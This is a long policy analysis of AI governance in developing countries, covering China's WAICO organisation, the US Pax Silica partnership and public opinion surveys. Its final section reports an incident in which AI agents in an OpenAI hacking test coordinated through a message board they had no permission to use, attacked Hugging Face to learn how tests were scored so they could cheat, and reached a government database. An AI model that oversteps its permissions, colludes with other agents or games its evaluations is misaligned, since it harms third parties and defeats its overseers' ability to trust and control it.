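The African Union, India and Brazil agree most closely on what they want to receive: affordable computing, more data in their own languages, domestic skills and a larger part in writing the rules. All three also appeal to sovereignty, but they mean different things by it. For the African Union's Peace and Security Council, it includes keeping data in Africa and letting Africans see source code. India wants the freedom to build its own models, with American chips if necessary, and Brazil wants the power to regulate foreign companies.

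India and Brazil are both large democracies with big domestic markets. Both fund national AI programmes and depend on foreign chips, and Cai and Guan rank Brazil 22nd and India 27th in the world for government readiness to use AI. Their narratives are also nearly the same. Yet Brazil has a bill with bans and duties, while India has voluntary guidelines, and they disagree about how much the UN should matter. Neither the narrative nor technical capacity explains these differences. Relations with Washington and the strength of domestic support for regulation are more likely explanations.

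The narrative's effect on policy toward severe risk is harder to judge because the African Union, India and Brazil have similar positions. Each has acknowledged severe risks in some form, but none has made them a priority in its main policy. The development-first narrative may have kept the subject low on their agendas despite their quite different interests. But none of them has a leading frontier laboratory to supervise, which could also explain the low priority. India may eventually provide evidence about which explanation is right. If it trains a model near the frontier and begins to test seriously for loss of control, its earlier reticence probably came from having little to test.

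### A third pole or coordination by issue

Some supporters hope that developing countries will become a third force in AI governance, alongside or between the United States and China. Cai and Guan think this unlikely in the near term, for three reasons. The group would include countries with capabilities as far apart as India's and Fiji's. Its members depend on different outsiders: some use American cloud services, others use Chinese infrastructure and open models, and others borrow rules from Europe or UNESCO. They also disagree about governance itself.

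The Fudan researchers sort developing countries into four types, only one of which is "development-first". That type includes most African Union members. Southeast Asian countries balance outside rules against their own needs. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia try to shape the rules or the infrastructure in the name of sovereignty, and small island states rely heavily on regional and international bodies. The researchers recognise differences within the types, but they put India and Brazil in the same subgroup, even though the two disagree on some of the questions that matter most for risk.

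Cai and Guan expect governments to coordinate loosely, issue by issue, rather than form a bloc. Governments would work together on affordable computing, open models, local-language data and AI in public services, and would take each subject to whichever forum suited them best. One early example is the joint communiqué on AI, data governance and digital public infrastructure (shared systems for identity, payments and data) that India, Brazil and South Africa issued during Brazil's G20 presidency. Cai and Guan admit that most of this coordination has so far produced declarations and working groups, without joint funds or purchasing.

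The forecast is based on about 22 countries and regions out of more than 150 economies, and the researchers describe their types as a snapshot from around 2025. They presented the report at the World AI Conference, China's main AI gathering, and China competes with the United States for partners in the South. A loose grouping of Southern countries that cooperates on open models would suit Chinese companies, which publish many of the best ones. That is a reason to read the recommendations carefully, but the forecast is consistent with what the African Union, India and Brazil have done.

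Countries that issue joint statements through the G77 at the UN can still make separate arrangements over chips, as India and Argentina have, so the statements do not refute the forecast. The group is most useful for requesting funds or training, because every member can support such requests, and less useful for deciding what to accept in return.

None of the four issues on the Fudan list is a severe risk. The researchers expect cooperation to begin where political sensitivity is low and the benefit to development is high. Limits on frontier models meet neither condition. If the researchers are right, a diplomat seeking support for such limits cannot expect to gain the South's support by persuading the G77, and would have to approach governments individually. The approach would have to vary by country, since Kenya already belongs to the network of safety institutes and Brazil has a bill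 with duties for general-purpose models.

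## What China offers developing countries and what it has delivered

China has built a foreign policy programme around the development-first position. In less than three years it went from issuing a statement of principles to setting up a treaty organisation in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). By November 2026, 38 countries had signed up to it. The programme promises much of what the G77 requests at the UN.

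### From principles to a treaty

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, highlights two of the initiative's principles: each country should decide for itself how to use AI, and AI should become a global public good, developed under the UN to narrow the gaps between countries. Both principles closely match the G77's own positions.

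In 2024 China took these ideas to the UN. It sponsored resolution 78/311, published an action plan on capacity-building in September and, with Zambia, launched the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building in December. In September 2025 the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security and economic grouping that includes China and Russia, welcomed all three in a declaration, according to a translation by GMT8 Press (2025).

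On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a permanent organisation, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports. China issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day, covering infrastructure, open-source cooperation, safety and capacity-building. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that the diplomat Ma Zhaoxu expected the organisation's first task to be drafting technical and ethical guidelines. By the time 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, capacity-building had become the first priority. Other governments may have wanted training more than guidelines, but China has not explained the change.

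### How WAICO works, and what it says about safety

A Council makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC. The Council can admit other states and international bodies as observers and set up working groups. Any state may join. In August 2026 the members had still not settled who would lead WAICO.

WAICO's first priority is capacity-building through training, joint research, technical cooperation and exchanges on policy. It will also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and help the UN carry out the Global Digital Compact. The matching role is similar to what the G77 asked of the UN's Dialogue in Geneva ten days before the signing, which was to arrange partnerships and technical help. China now proposes to do this outside the UN, through a body it started and hosts, with Chinese companies among the obvious suppliers.

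On safety, the members aim to reduce risks and to promote AI that is safe, ethical and trustworthy. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) gives the goal as development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Neither account describes a threshold, a duty to test models or a right to inspect them. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis by the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, a Chinese body, that credits WAICO with much more, including common rules for classifying the risks of large models, joint work against AI-enabled attacks, and a dedicated fund for training and computing. The ministry's account of the signing mentions no fund, so the fund may be a hope rather than a term of the agreement.

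China said more about the dangers of AI in the chair's statement from the AI conference that opened in Shanghai the next day. In the statement, published by Jiemian as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting*, the hosts want AI always to remain "under human control". They ask the world's leading AI companies to proceed prudently, put guardrails on their models, and guard against systemic risks from frontier systems. They also want clear limits on what AI agents may decide, and emergency mechanisms for misuse by terrorists. The New Delhi Declaration, issued five months earlier, mentioned none of these dangers.

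A host issues a chair's statement on its own authority, so no other government had to accept those passages. Still, China evidently did not expect talk of frontier risk to put off the developing countries it was courting. It did keep frontier risk separate from development. The statement's paragraph on WAICO covers the AI divide, sovereignty and equality, and gives the organisation no role in supervising frontier companies.

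### Who has joined

The founders include Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives Signing the*, 2026), bringing the total to 37.

A foreign ministry spokesman gave the figure of 38 on 9 November but did not name the newest member, according to the state news agency Xinhua's report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). China's legislature had approved the treaty three days earlier, in the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). That made China the first country to ratify it.

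Nearly 30 of the 37 countries on the August list belong to the G77, and they make up less than a quarter of its members. Thirteen are African, about a quarter of the continent's countries. India, Bangladesh, Egypt, Mexico, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia are absent. Thailand's prime minister attended the Shanghai conference, but Thailand had not signed. At least 100 of the states that co-sponsored resolution 78/311 had not joined WAICO by November. Many governments will support China's ideas at the UN without joining an organisation it hosts, or at least without joining quickly.

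SESEC cites an estimate by a Chinese state-linked centre that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. But their share of the world's population is closer to 40% by ordinary figures, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that share.

India's absence was foreseeable. It belongs to the SCO but is not among the nine member states named in the opening of the 2025 declaration on AI, which Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces. All nine have since joined WAICO. India competes with China to speak for developing countries and was already in Pax Silica. It would gain little from an organisation in which its main rival is the host and the largest supplier.

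### What has arrived so far

WAICO itself has delivered almost nothing yet because it is still being set up. The day after the signing, Chinese officials met the other signatories to discuss how to get it running and offered to share more of what China has developed, according to Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026). In November the foreign ministry still described starting real operations as work to be done.

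The ministry's accounts of the signing, the ratification and its ambassador's speech in Geneva on AI divides give no figures for workshops held, people trained or computing supplied, although China's wider programme is older and should be easier to measure. Tanner and colleagues report that, at the Shanghai conference, China's planning agency published a collection of successful AI projects covering more than 20 countries. The figure is Beijing's own, and a collection of successes leaves out failed projects. The number of countries also does not show whether a project was a donation, a loan or an ordinary sale.

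Universities also run a Global AI Capacity Development Network, whose members met at the conference. Fudan University, one of the Chinese universities promoting the work, published the main account of that meeting, *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026). Such a network can be useful, but a convincing measure of it would be the number of officials or engineers who go on to do something they could not do before. Training programmes usually report attendance, which does not measure this.

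Outside assessments of what China has delivered mostly point to open-weight models. At a Brookings meeting of experts a week after the signing, some participants suggested that China had built capacity abroad more through its companies' open models than through diplomatic commitments, and described WAICO as closer to an exercise in "optics". An Asian diplomat was more positive, telling Reuters that China "has been making inroads with Southeast Asian countries" on AI capacity-building, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Both assessments are impressions rather than counts. Brookings also receives unrestricted donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which compete with Chinese firms.

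Ten of WAICO's 29 founders were African, so the experts were wrong to think it had few African participants. They had a better case that few signatories were high-level. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, but Russia sent a deputy chief of staff. Brazil sent Esther Dweck, its minister for management and innovation in public services, according to a caption in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial de* (2026). Ambassadors or other diplomats signed for most of the countries that joined late.

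Open models are an unusual form of aid because companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek release them for commercial reasons, to rich and poor countries alike, and anyone can download them without joining anything. Running and adapting them takes chips, electricity and engineers, which poorer countries lack. The models therefore lower the price of access considerably but leave most of the AI divide in place. They may also become less open. Participants at the Brookings meeting noticed that Chinese companies were withholding or staging some releases under commercial pressure.

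### The American counter-offer

Besides the export finance it promoted in New Delhi, the United States has Pax Silica, a supply-chain partnership that the State Department launched in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten partners joined around the time of a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The new partners were Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. At the summit, the United States and 34 other nations signed a statement on an AI Opportunity Partnership, which favours a "pro-growth" approach to AI.

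On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The total would be at most $150 million, a twentieth of the fund that Guterres wants. The money would pay for a system that certifies where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from and speeds them through customs, starting with Panama's ports. This could help countries that trade in such goods, but it would not provide computing power to, for example, a university in Malawi.

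Several of the experts questioned what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had no public framework or roadmap. Many of its signatories wanted assurances that they would keep their access to American frontier models, because Washington had held up the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A government that builds its services on a model hosted in an American cloud can lose access if Washington decides to cut it off. Nobody can take back an open-weight model that a government has already downloaded, which is a real advantage of the Chinese offer, but the government has no guarantee of getting the next version.

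China uses this contrast to its advantage. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva and Other* (2026). The definition is aimed at American pressure over chips and suppliers. But like the American idea of sovereignty, it lets a country choose what it buys and gives it no part in writing the rules.

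Neither China nor the United States publicly asks for a safety commitment in return for its help. China could make WAICO membership conditional on reporting AI incidents, and the United States could attach testing requirements to its exports. Apparently neither wants to risk losing a partner to the other by setting such conditions.

### Comparing the memberships

SESEC calls WAICO a counterpart for developing countries to the Global Partnership on AI, an OECD-hosted group of mostly richer countries. Several governments belong to both, or to WAICO and another group in which Western countries are prominent.

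| Country | WAICO, August 2026 | Other AI groupings |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Founder | Pax Silica, from June 2026 |
| Brazil | Founder | Global Partnership on AI |
| Kenya | Founder | International network of AI safety institutes |
| Senegal and Serbia | Founders | Global Partnership on AI |
| Georgia | Signed on 31 July | Council of Europe convention on AI, signed in September 2024 |
| India | Not a member | Pax Silica, from February 2026; Global Partnership on AI |
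| Argentina | Not a member | Pax Silica, from June 2026; Global Partnership on AI |

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica and signed the WAICO agreement within about three weeks. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, then told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. This looks like hedging, or staying on good terms with rival powers to avoid depending on either. Kazakhstan has good reason to hedge because it borders both China and Russia and has minerals that American industry wants. Hedging also requires little commitment, since the Pax Silica declaration is not binding and WAICO is open to all. Brazil and Kenya took part in the G7's June summit in France as partner countries and signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai a month later.

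However, Kazakhstan was the only one of the ten June recruits to Pax Silica that also joined WAICO. No Latin American country joined both. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Washington's partnership in June, while Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua and Venezuela joined Beijing's organisation in July. These ten countries all belong to the G77 and had backed the same statement in Geneva, so a common narrative about development did not decide which offer they took. Existing relations with Washington explain the split better, at least for Argentina and Cuba.

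### Does help buy agreement?

WAICO's membership is poor evidence that China trades technology for diplomatic support, because the members signed before the organisation had any aid to give. They may still have signed because they expected later rewards, or in return for Chinese favours in other areas, such as loans and trade.

It is also hard to identify what these countries conceded. Sovereignty, capacity-building and a central role for the UN were G77 positions long before China put them into a treaty, so on these points China adopted developing countries' language more than they adopted China's. The nine SCO states had endorsed China's programme a year earlier, so they probably already agreed with the body they were joining. Cause and effect are also hard to separate on the American side. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposes early regulation of AI, but he was a free-market campaigner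 long before his country joined Pax Silica.

Better evidence would come from an issue on which a member's interests differ from China's. Brazil's AI bill, for example, would bind Chinese companies as well as American ones. If Brazil's lawmakers exempted Chinese suppliers after their government joined WAICO, the suspicion would look much stronger. Votes on technical standards could also provide evidence, particularly if members began to support Chinese proposals they had previously opposed. WAICO is too new for either comparison.

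### Dependence or bargaining power

Critics worry most about standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions. In the chair's statement, China also says it wants countries to recognise one another's standards. A shared standard saves money, since a product tested in one country can be sold in another. But most members have little technical capacity, so China will write most of the drafts. A ministry might start with a free Chinese model, train its staff on it, buy hardware that suits it, and then base its purchasing rules on tests the model already passes. Each step is sensible, but together they would make it hard for a rival supplier to compete.

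SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure lending. It leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to Chinese-led standards by default. The outcome matters to European standards bodies because they promote their own standards in the same markets.

The complaint about human rights can be checked against the Shanghai chair's statement, which refers to workers' rights, property rights in data, and equal rights for countries, but not to human rights as such. The Zhongjiao institute says that China's submission to the UN treats development as a fundamental human right in the digital era. Many poorer governments share that view, but it leaves out the protection citizens may need from those governments when they buy surveillance systems. WAICO's members remain free to accept stronger rules elsewhere. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council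 of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy* lists Georgia among the first signatories of that binding treaty but records no Georgian ratification.

Supporters reply that most developing countries are already dependent, and that a second supplier reduces that dependence. Hasan Muhammad, a columnist in Karachi, argues in China Economic Net's *WAICO 2026 Signals a Shift in Global Tech Governance* (2026) that unilateral governance is giving way to something more representative. The outlet is state-owned, but the argument does not depend on who publishes it. A government that can turn to Shanghai has a better chance of favourable terms from Washington, and vice versa. The experts at the Brookings meeting said some companies were similarly turning to Chinese models where American ones cost too much or were hard to get, or were using both.

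This reply is much stronger for some members than for others. Kazakhstan can credibly threaten to go elsewhere, but Iran and Cuba cannot because they are under heavy American sanctions, and for them WAICO may replace one kind of dependence with another. There is also no public example yet of a member getting a cheaper contract or a better licence because it joined.

Bargaining power within WAICO will depend on how the Council votes and who funds the organization. If China covers most of the budget, the other members may hesitate to oppose it. But they will also have regular access to the government that regulates many of the world's leading AI companies. They could ask it for early warning of dangerous capabilities, or for help testing Chinese models in their own languages before hospitals and banks adopt them. Both requests would fit under capacity-building. Kenya is well placed to make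 them because it already belongs to the network of safety institutes.

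## What opinion surveys show

A government's case for putting development first is stronger if its citizens agree, and polls suggest that they partly do. People in developing countries generally expect to gain from AI, but many also worry about jobs and inequality, and a large minority had heard nothing about AI before being surveyed. The results depend so much on how pollsters reach people and phrase their questions that two surveys from the same year can have opposite main findings.

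### Excitement in online surveys

For *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the polling company Ipsos interviewed 23,532 adults online in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026. Overall, almost as many people were excited about AI as were nervous about it, and people were often both. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. This fits the view that the South sees AI as an opportunity and the North sees it as a danger.

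Even in online surveys, hope and worry have grown together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI data, reports that 59% of respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products in 2025, up from 55% a year earlier, while 52% said the products made them nervous. Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand were among the most optimistic countries. Nervousness rose most in India, by 14 percentage points in one year.

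Online surveys miss people who are offline, who are the majority in low-income countries. Ipsos (2026) acknowledges that its Indian respondents are more urban and from higher social classes than the country as a whole. This skew probably makes the public look keener on AI than it is, because in surveys that reach a wider range of people, those who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI.

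The Future Investment Initiative Institute, a Saudi foundation, surveyed 61,316 people in 32 countries in August and September 2025. According to TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa*, 92% of the Nigerians and Ghanaians surveyed said that AI mattered daily. But in face-to-face interviews earlier that year, 32% of Nigerians had heard nothing at all about AI. The two figures cannot both describe the whole Nigerian public. The foundation is also based in a country that is investing heavily in AI.

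### What people said in face-to-face interviews

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. The survey covered 28,333 adults in 24 countries, interviewed between January and April 2025, together with separate samples in the United States. Pew interviewed people face to face in all eight of the developing countries listed below. The survey asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people feel, and offered three answers.

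| Country | Had heard nothing about AI | More excited than concerned | More concerned than excited | Equally both | No answer on feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 35% | 16% | 19% | 39% | 26% |
| Indonesia | 43% | 14% | 32% | 49% | 5% |
| Kenya | 49% | 17% | 31% | 43% | 10% |
| Nigeria | 32% | 20% | 24% | 36% | 20% |
| South Africa | 34% | 18% | 30% | 42% | 10% |
| Argentina | 28% | 13% | 39% | 41% | 6% |
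| Brazil | 30% | 10% | 48% | 37% | 5% |
| Mexico | 27% | 13% | 35% | 47% | 6% |
| Median of 25 countries | 14% | 16% | 34% | 42% | – |

Concern was more common than excitement in all eight countries, though only slightly in India and Nigeria. The regional contrast that Ipsos found disappears for Latin America, where concern was above the median in all three countries. Brazilians were almost as worried as Americans, half of whom were mainly concerned. People in the five Asian and African countries were less worried than those in the median country but hardly more excited, and many were undecided or had no view.

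Some of the opinions people gave were very new. Before asking about awareness, the interviewer described AI as technology "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do". In Kenya, 49% then said they had heard nothing about it, yet only 10% declined to say how it made them feel. At least 39% of the Kenyan sample, and at least 38% of the Indonesian sample, therefore gave an opinion on something they had just learned of. These answers may be sincere, but they could easily change, so diplomats can't treat them as much of a mandate.

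### Opposite headlines in September 2026

Pew and the polling company Gallup each published results from 37 countries within a week of each other in September 2026. Pew's results are mostly gloomy (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Its survey that year covered more than 45,000 people, interviewed between February and May (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally*). Gallup's results look much more positive, with more adults expressing positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of its 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

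The two organisations did not survey the same countries, but the form of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Pew makes people weigh excitement against concern. Gallup tried a similar question in 48 trial interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom while preparing its 2026 survey. Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that people resisted having to choose between hope and worry. One Indian woman said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup therefore asked a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling, so a person who is both happy and worried counts towards both totals.

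Gallup also doesn't ask people who have never heard of AI about their attitudes toward it. In a country like Kenya, this could remove a large part of the sample, and those who remain would be better educated and more often online. Microsoft, which sells AI, is Gallup's partner in the project, but Gallup has published good reasons for the design.

Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, adds that worry is high in Western countries. According to Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, people in rich countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". Within many countries, however, Poushter and colleagues found that people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be excited about it, so developing countries will not necessarily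 become more fearful as they use AI more. Something else about rich countries, such as their age structure or the kinds of jobs people fear losing, may explain the worry there.

### Benefits, jobs and inequality

The best evidence that people share their governments' wish for access comes from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), which surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 21 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. It interviewed them by telephone everywhere except Germany and the United States. The slides for UNDP's *A matter of choice* list 1,030 interviews in India, 1,004 in Bangladesh, 1,000 in Nigeria and 1,002 in the Comoros, which pollsters rarely include. A telephone survey can reach people who are offline, but it misses those without a phone, who are often the poorest.

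UNDP groups countries by the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in countries with low or medium scores, only 14.4% of people had used AI for health, education or work in the previous month. About two-thirds expected to do so within a year, compared with 45.9% in the countries with the highest scores. UNDP's *Human Development progress slows to a 35-year low* (2025) reports that 70% of people in the low and medium group expected AI to make them more productive. These answers show strong demand for access, but they are hopes rather than forecasts, since use would have to rise more than fourfold in a year.

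Young people seem to be especially hopeful about AI. In 2026, Anna Barford, Anthony Mugeere and Giulia Occhini surveyed 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in ten African and South Asian countries. *What Will AI Do for Us?* (2026), their article in allAfrica, describes young adults there as generally more optimistic than their Western peers about what AI can do for their work and social lives. Nearly 80% expected AI to improve their education, according to the version in Stuff. The survey averaged fewer than 200 people per country, which is too few for reliable national figures. Attitudes also differed sharply by age in Brazil, where 32% of adults under 35 were mainly concerned about AI in 2025, compared with 60% of those aged 50 and over.

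The surveys conflict most over jobs. Across the 21 countries in the UNDP survey, half of respondents thought AI could automate their jobs, but six in ten expected a positive effect on their employment and only 13% expected job losses, IISD reports. In Pew's 2026 survey, people in almost every country were more likely to expect AI to destroy jobs than to create them. The only exception was Nigeria, where 27% expected AI to create jobs and 26% expected it to destroy them, according to Pew figures published by the Russian news agency APN.

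People may be thinking of AI's effects on themselves when they answer one survey and its effects on society when they answer another. In Gallup's trial interviews, some participants wanted to separate the two, and one British participant was worried mainly for people starting their careers. Someone can sensibly expect AI to help with their own work and still think that it will leave fewer jobs in the country. If people are answering the surveys in this way, the UNDP result is better evidence that they want to use AI, and the Pew result is better evidence of how they think it will affect society.

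Pew also asked whether AI would widen or narrow the gap between rich and poor. In all 37 countries, more people expected AI to widen the gap than to narrow it. Pakistanis were the most hopeful, but only 24% expected it to narrow. At the UN, developing countries mostly talk about the gap between countries and ask for technology to close it. Their citizens seem to doubt that the gains will reach poorer people, and giving a national laboratory more computing power would not by itself resolve that doubt.

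### Whom people trust to regulate AI

In 2025, Pew asked people how much they trusted their own country, the United States, China and the European Union "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". The figures below combine the answers "a lot of trust" and "some trust".

| Country | Own country | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 64% | 27% | 44% |
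| Indonesia | 74% | 54% | 64% | 58% |
| South Africa | 64% | 50% | 57% | 42% |
| Kenya | 54% | 62% | 61% | 58% |
| Mexico | 50% | 24% | 38% | 35% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 79% | 79% | 72% |
| Brazil | 36% | 35% | 32% | 26% |
| Argentina | 33% | 35% | 39% | 31% |

Trusting a regulator is different from wanting strict rules. A Brazilian who distrusts the government may want a tougher law for that reason, or no law at all. Still, the figures show that enthusiasm for AI need not mean hostility to regulation. In Indonesia, 81% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 69% of those who were mainly concerned. In Argentina, the shares were 47% and 23%. Excited Argentines are the most confident that their country could regulate AI well, even though President Milei promised not to regulate it in advance.

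Many governments ask for sovereignty over AI policy, but public support for it varies widely. Indians trust their own country to regulate AI far more than they trust any outside power. Kenyans trust all three outside powers slightly more than their own country, and Nigerians trust them much more. A Nigerian diplomat who opposes foreign oversight of AI on sovereignty grounds is defending a principle that many Nigerians may not care much about. However, the answers partly reflect general feelings about each power, and trusting the United States to regulate AI does not necessarily mean wanting it to regulate AI in Nigeria.

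Public trust in China also does little to explain which countries have joined its AI organisation. Nigerians trusted China more than any other public surveyed, but Nigeria had not joined by August 2026. Brazil was a founding member, though only about a third of Brazilians trusted China on this issue. Trust and membership match most clearly in India, where public trust in China was low and the government did not join.

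### Severe risks, and what officials think

Few surveys in developing countries ask about catastrophic risk, so people may not mention it because they are not asked. In Gallup's trial interviews, a South African business owner proudly called ChatGPT his fifteenth employee, worried about jobs in his country, and then said, "This thing is gonna kill us," explaining that it knows people's weaknesses. A multiple-choice question about excitement and concern would not have recorded these remarks, though he was only one of 48 participants and his views cannot be generalised.

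The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The result does not show whether these respondents were thinking of job losses, widespread fake videos or a system beyond human control.

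Officials' views matter more for negotiations than public opinion, since officials write the instructions that delegates follow. Governments most often chose capacity-building in their submissions to the Global Dialogue, but those submissions are not a survey. Ipsos notes that AI became the top concern of experts in the insurer AXA's 2026 risk report, but those experts were not specifically from developing countries. A more useful study would have officials in digital, finance and defence ministries rank loss of control and biological misuse against exclusion and lost jobs, then state what they would give up to reduce the risk they ranked first.

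### Does opinion follow the official narrative?

Older surveys show that people in poorer countries have not always been hopeful about AI. In 2021, the World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the British charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, asked 125,000 people in 121 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. The foundation reports that 39% worldwide expected mostly help and 28% mostly harm. In Eastern Africa, 51% expected mostly harm, compared with 13% in Eastern Asia. Roupakia notes that in Southeast Asia, 36% of men and 30% of women expected mostly help, below the world averages of 42% and 35%. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, the 2019 poll found Latin Americans among the most sceptical.

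Southeast Asia and Latin America now rank among the regions most enthusiastic about AI in online surveys. Governments' promises about development may have changed people's minds, but ChatGPT also appeared between the earlier surveys and the online ones, and the two kinds of survey reach different people. No survey series used the same question and method throughout the period, so the effect of the official narrative is hard to isolate.

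Pew's results offer some evidence that opinion follows politics. In most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. India's 89% may therefore partly measure approval of the government. But the narrative has evidently not persuaded people on everything. Nervousness in India rose sharply just as the government was promoting AI and preparing to host a summit about its benefits, and people everywhere expect more inequality despite official promises of inclusion.

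It is easiest to imagine public opinion influencing policy in Brazil and India. Brazil has a worried public and a bill with bans and duties, while India has a calmer, more trusting public and voluntary guidelines. This fits the idea that domestic support for regulation helps explain why two governments with similar narratives chose different rules. However, Brazil's Senate passed its bill a few weeks before Pew began its interviews, and the debate over the bill could have raised concern as well as responded to it. By 2026 the share of Brazilians who were mainly concerned about AI had risen from 48% to 52%, with much of the increase among the young. In Kenya and Indonesia, where more than four in ten adults had heard nothing about AI in 2025, voters were in no position to press their governments to prioritise either access to AI or its safety.

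## The charges of luxury and gatekeeping, tested

People who object to the frontier-risk agenda on behalf of developing countries often combine three complaints. They say that worrying about severe risks from AI is a luxury for the rich, that it takes attention and money from more urgent needs, and that safety rules let a few states and companies keep advanced AI for themselves. A government can accept one of these complaints and reject the others, and different evidence is relevant to each. Nigeria's refusal to give in to "paranoia", for example, is close to the complaint about luxury and has little to do with who controls the technology.

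### The Security Council briefing of 23 September 2026

The UN Security Council took up the safety of frontier AI after an incident at OpenAI in July. The company was testing its models' hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The test used AI agents, which are systems that use software tools over many steps to reach a goal, and the agents were set to work separately. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) summarises what outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research later found. About 1,200 agents contacted each other through a message board they had no permission to use, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The main purpose was apparently to learn how the tests were automatically scored so as to cheat. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to pass information to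 others.

OpenAI halted the tests on 19 July and two days later disclosed its link to the attack. The Center on International Cooperation reports that Australia's prime minister revealed on the day of the briefing that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics.

France chaired the Security Council that month and had to explain why a body concerned with war and peace should discuss AI. It argued that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain, particularly in cyber operations, biology and chemistry. The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, added that developers must not expand AI's capabilities faster than people learn to understand, assess and control them, and wanted governments to write common rules within the UN, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚绪谦 and 谭晶晶, 2026), a Xinhua report.

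Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that four guests briefed the Council. Yoshua Bengio listed concentration of power as a major threat, alongside misuse and loss of control. Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding common tests and ways to verify commitments.

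Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, which was attacked, yet his conclusions were the closest to what many developing countries say. He thought the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including the gap between a few countries and everyone else. He wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do, and wanted more open-source tools. He also warned against letting fear drive decisions.

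All three companies that briefed the Council were American. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, had reported that two Chinese developers were also expected to speak, but neither is among the four briefers Xinhua listed.

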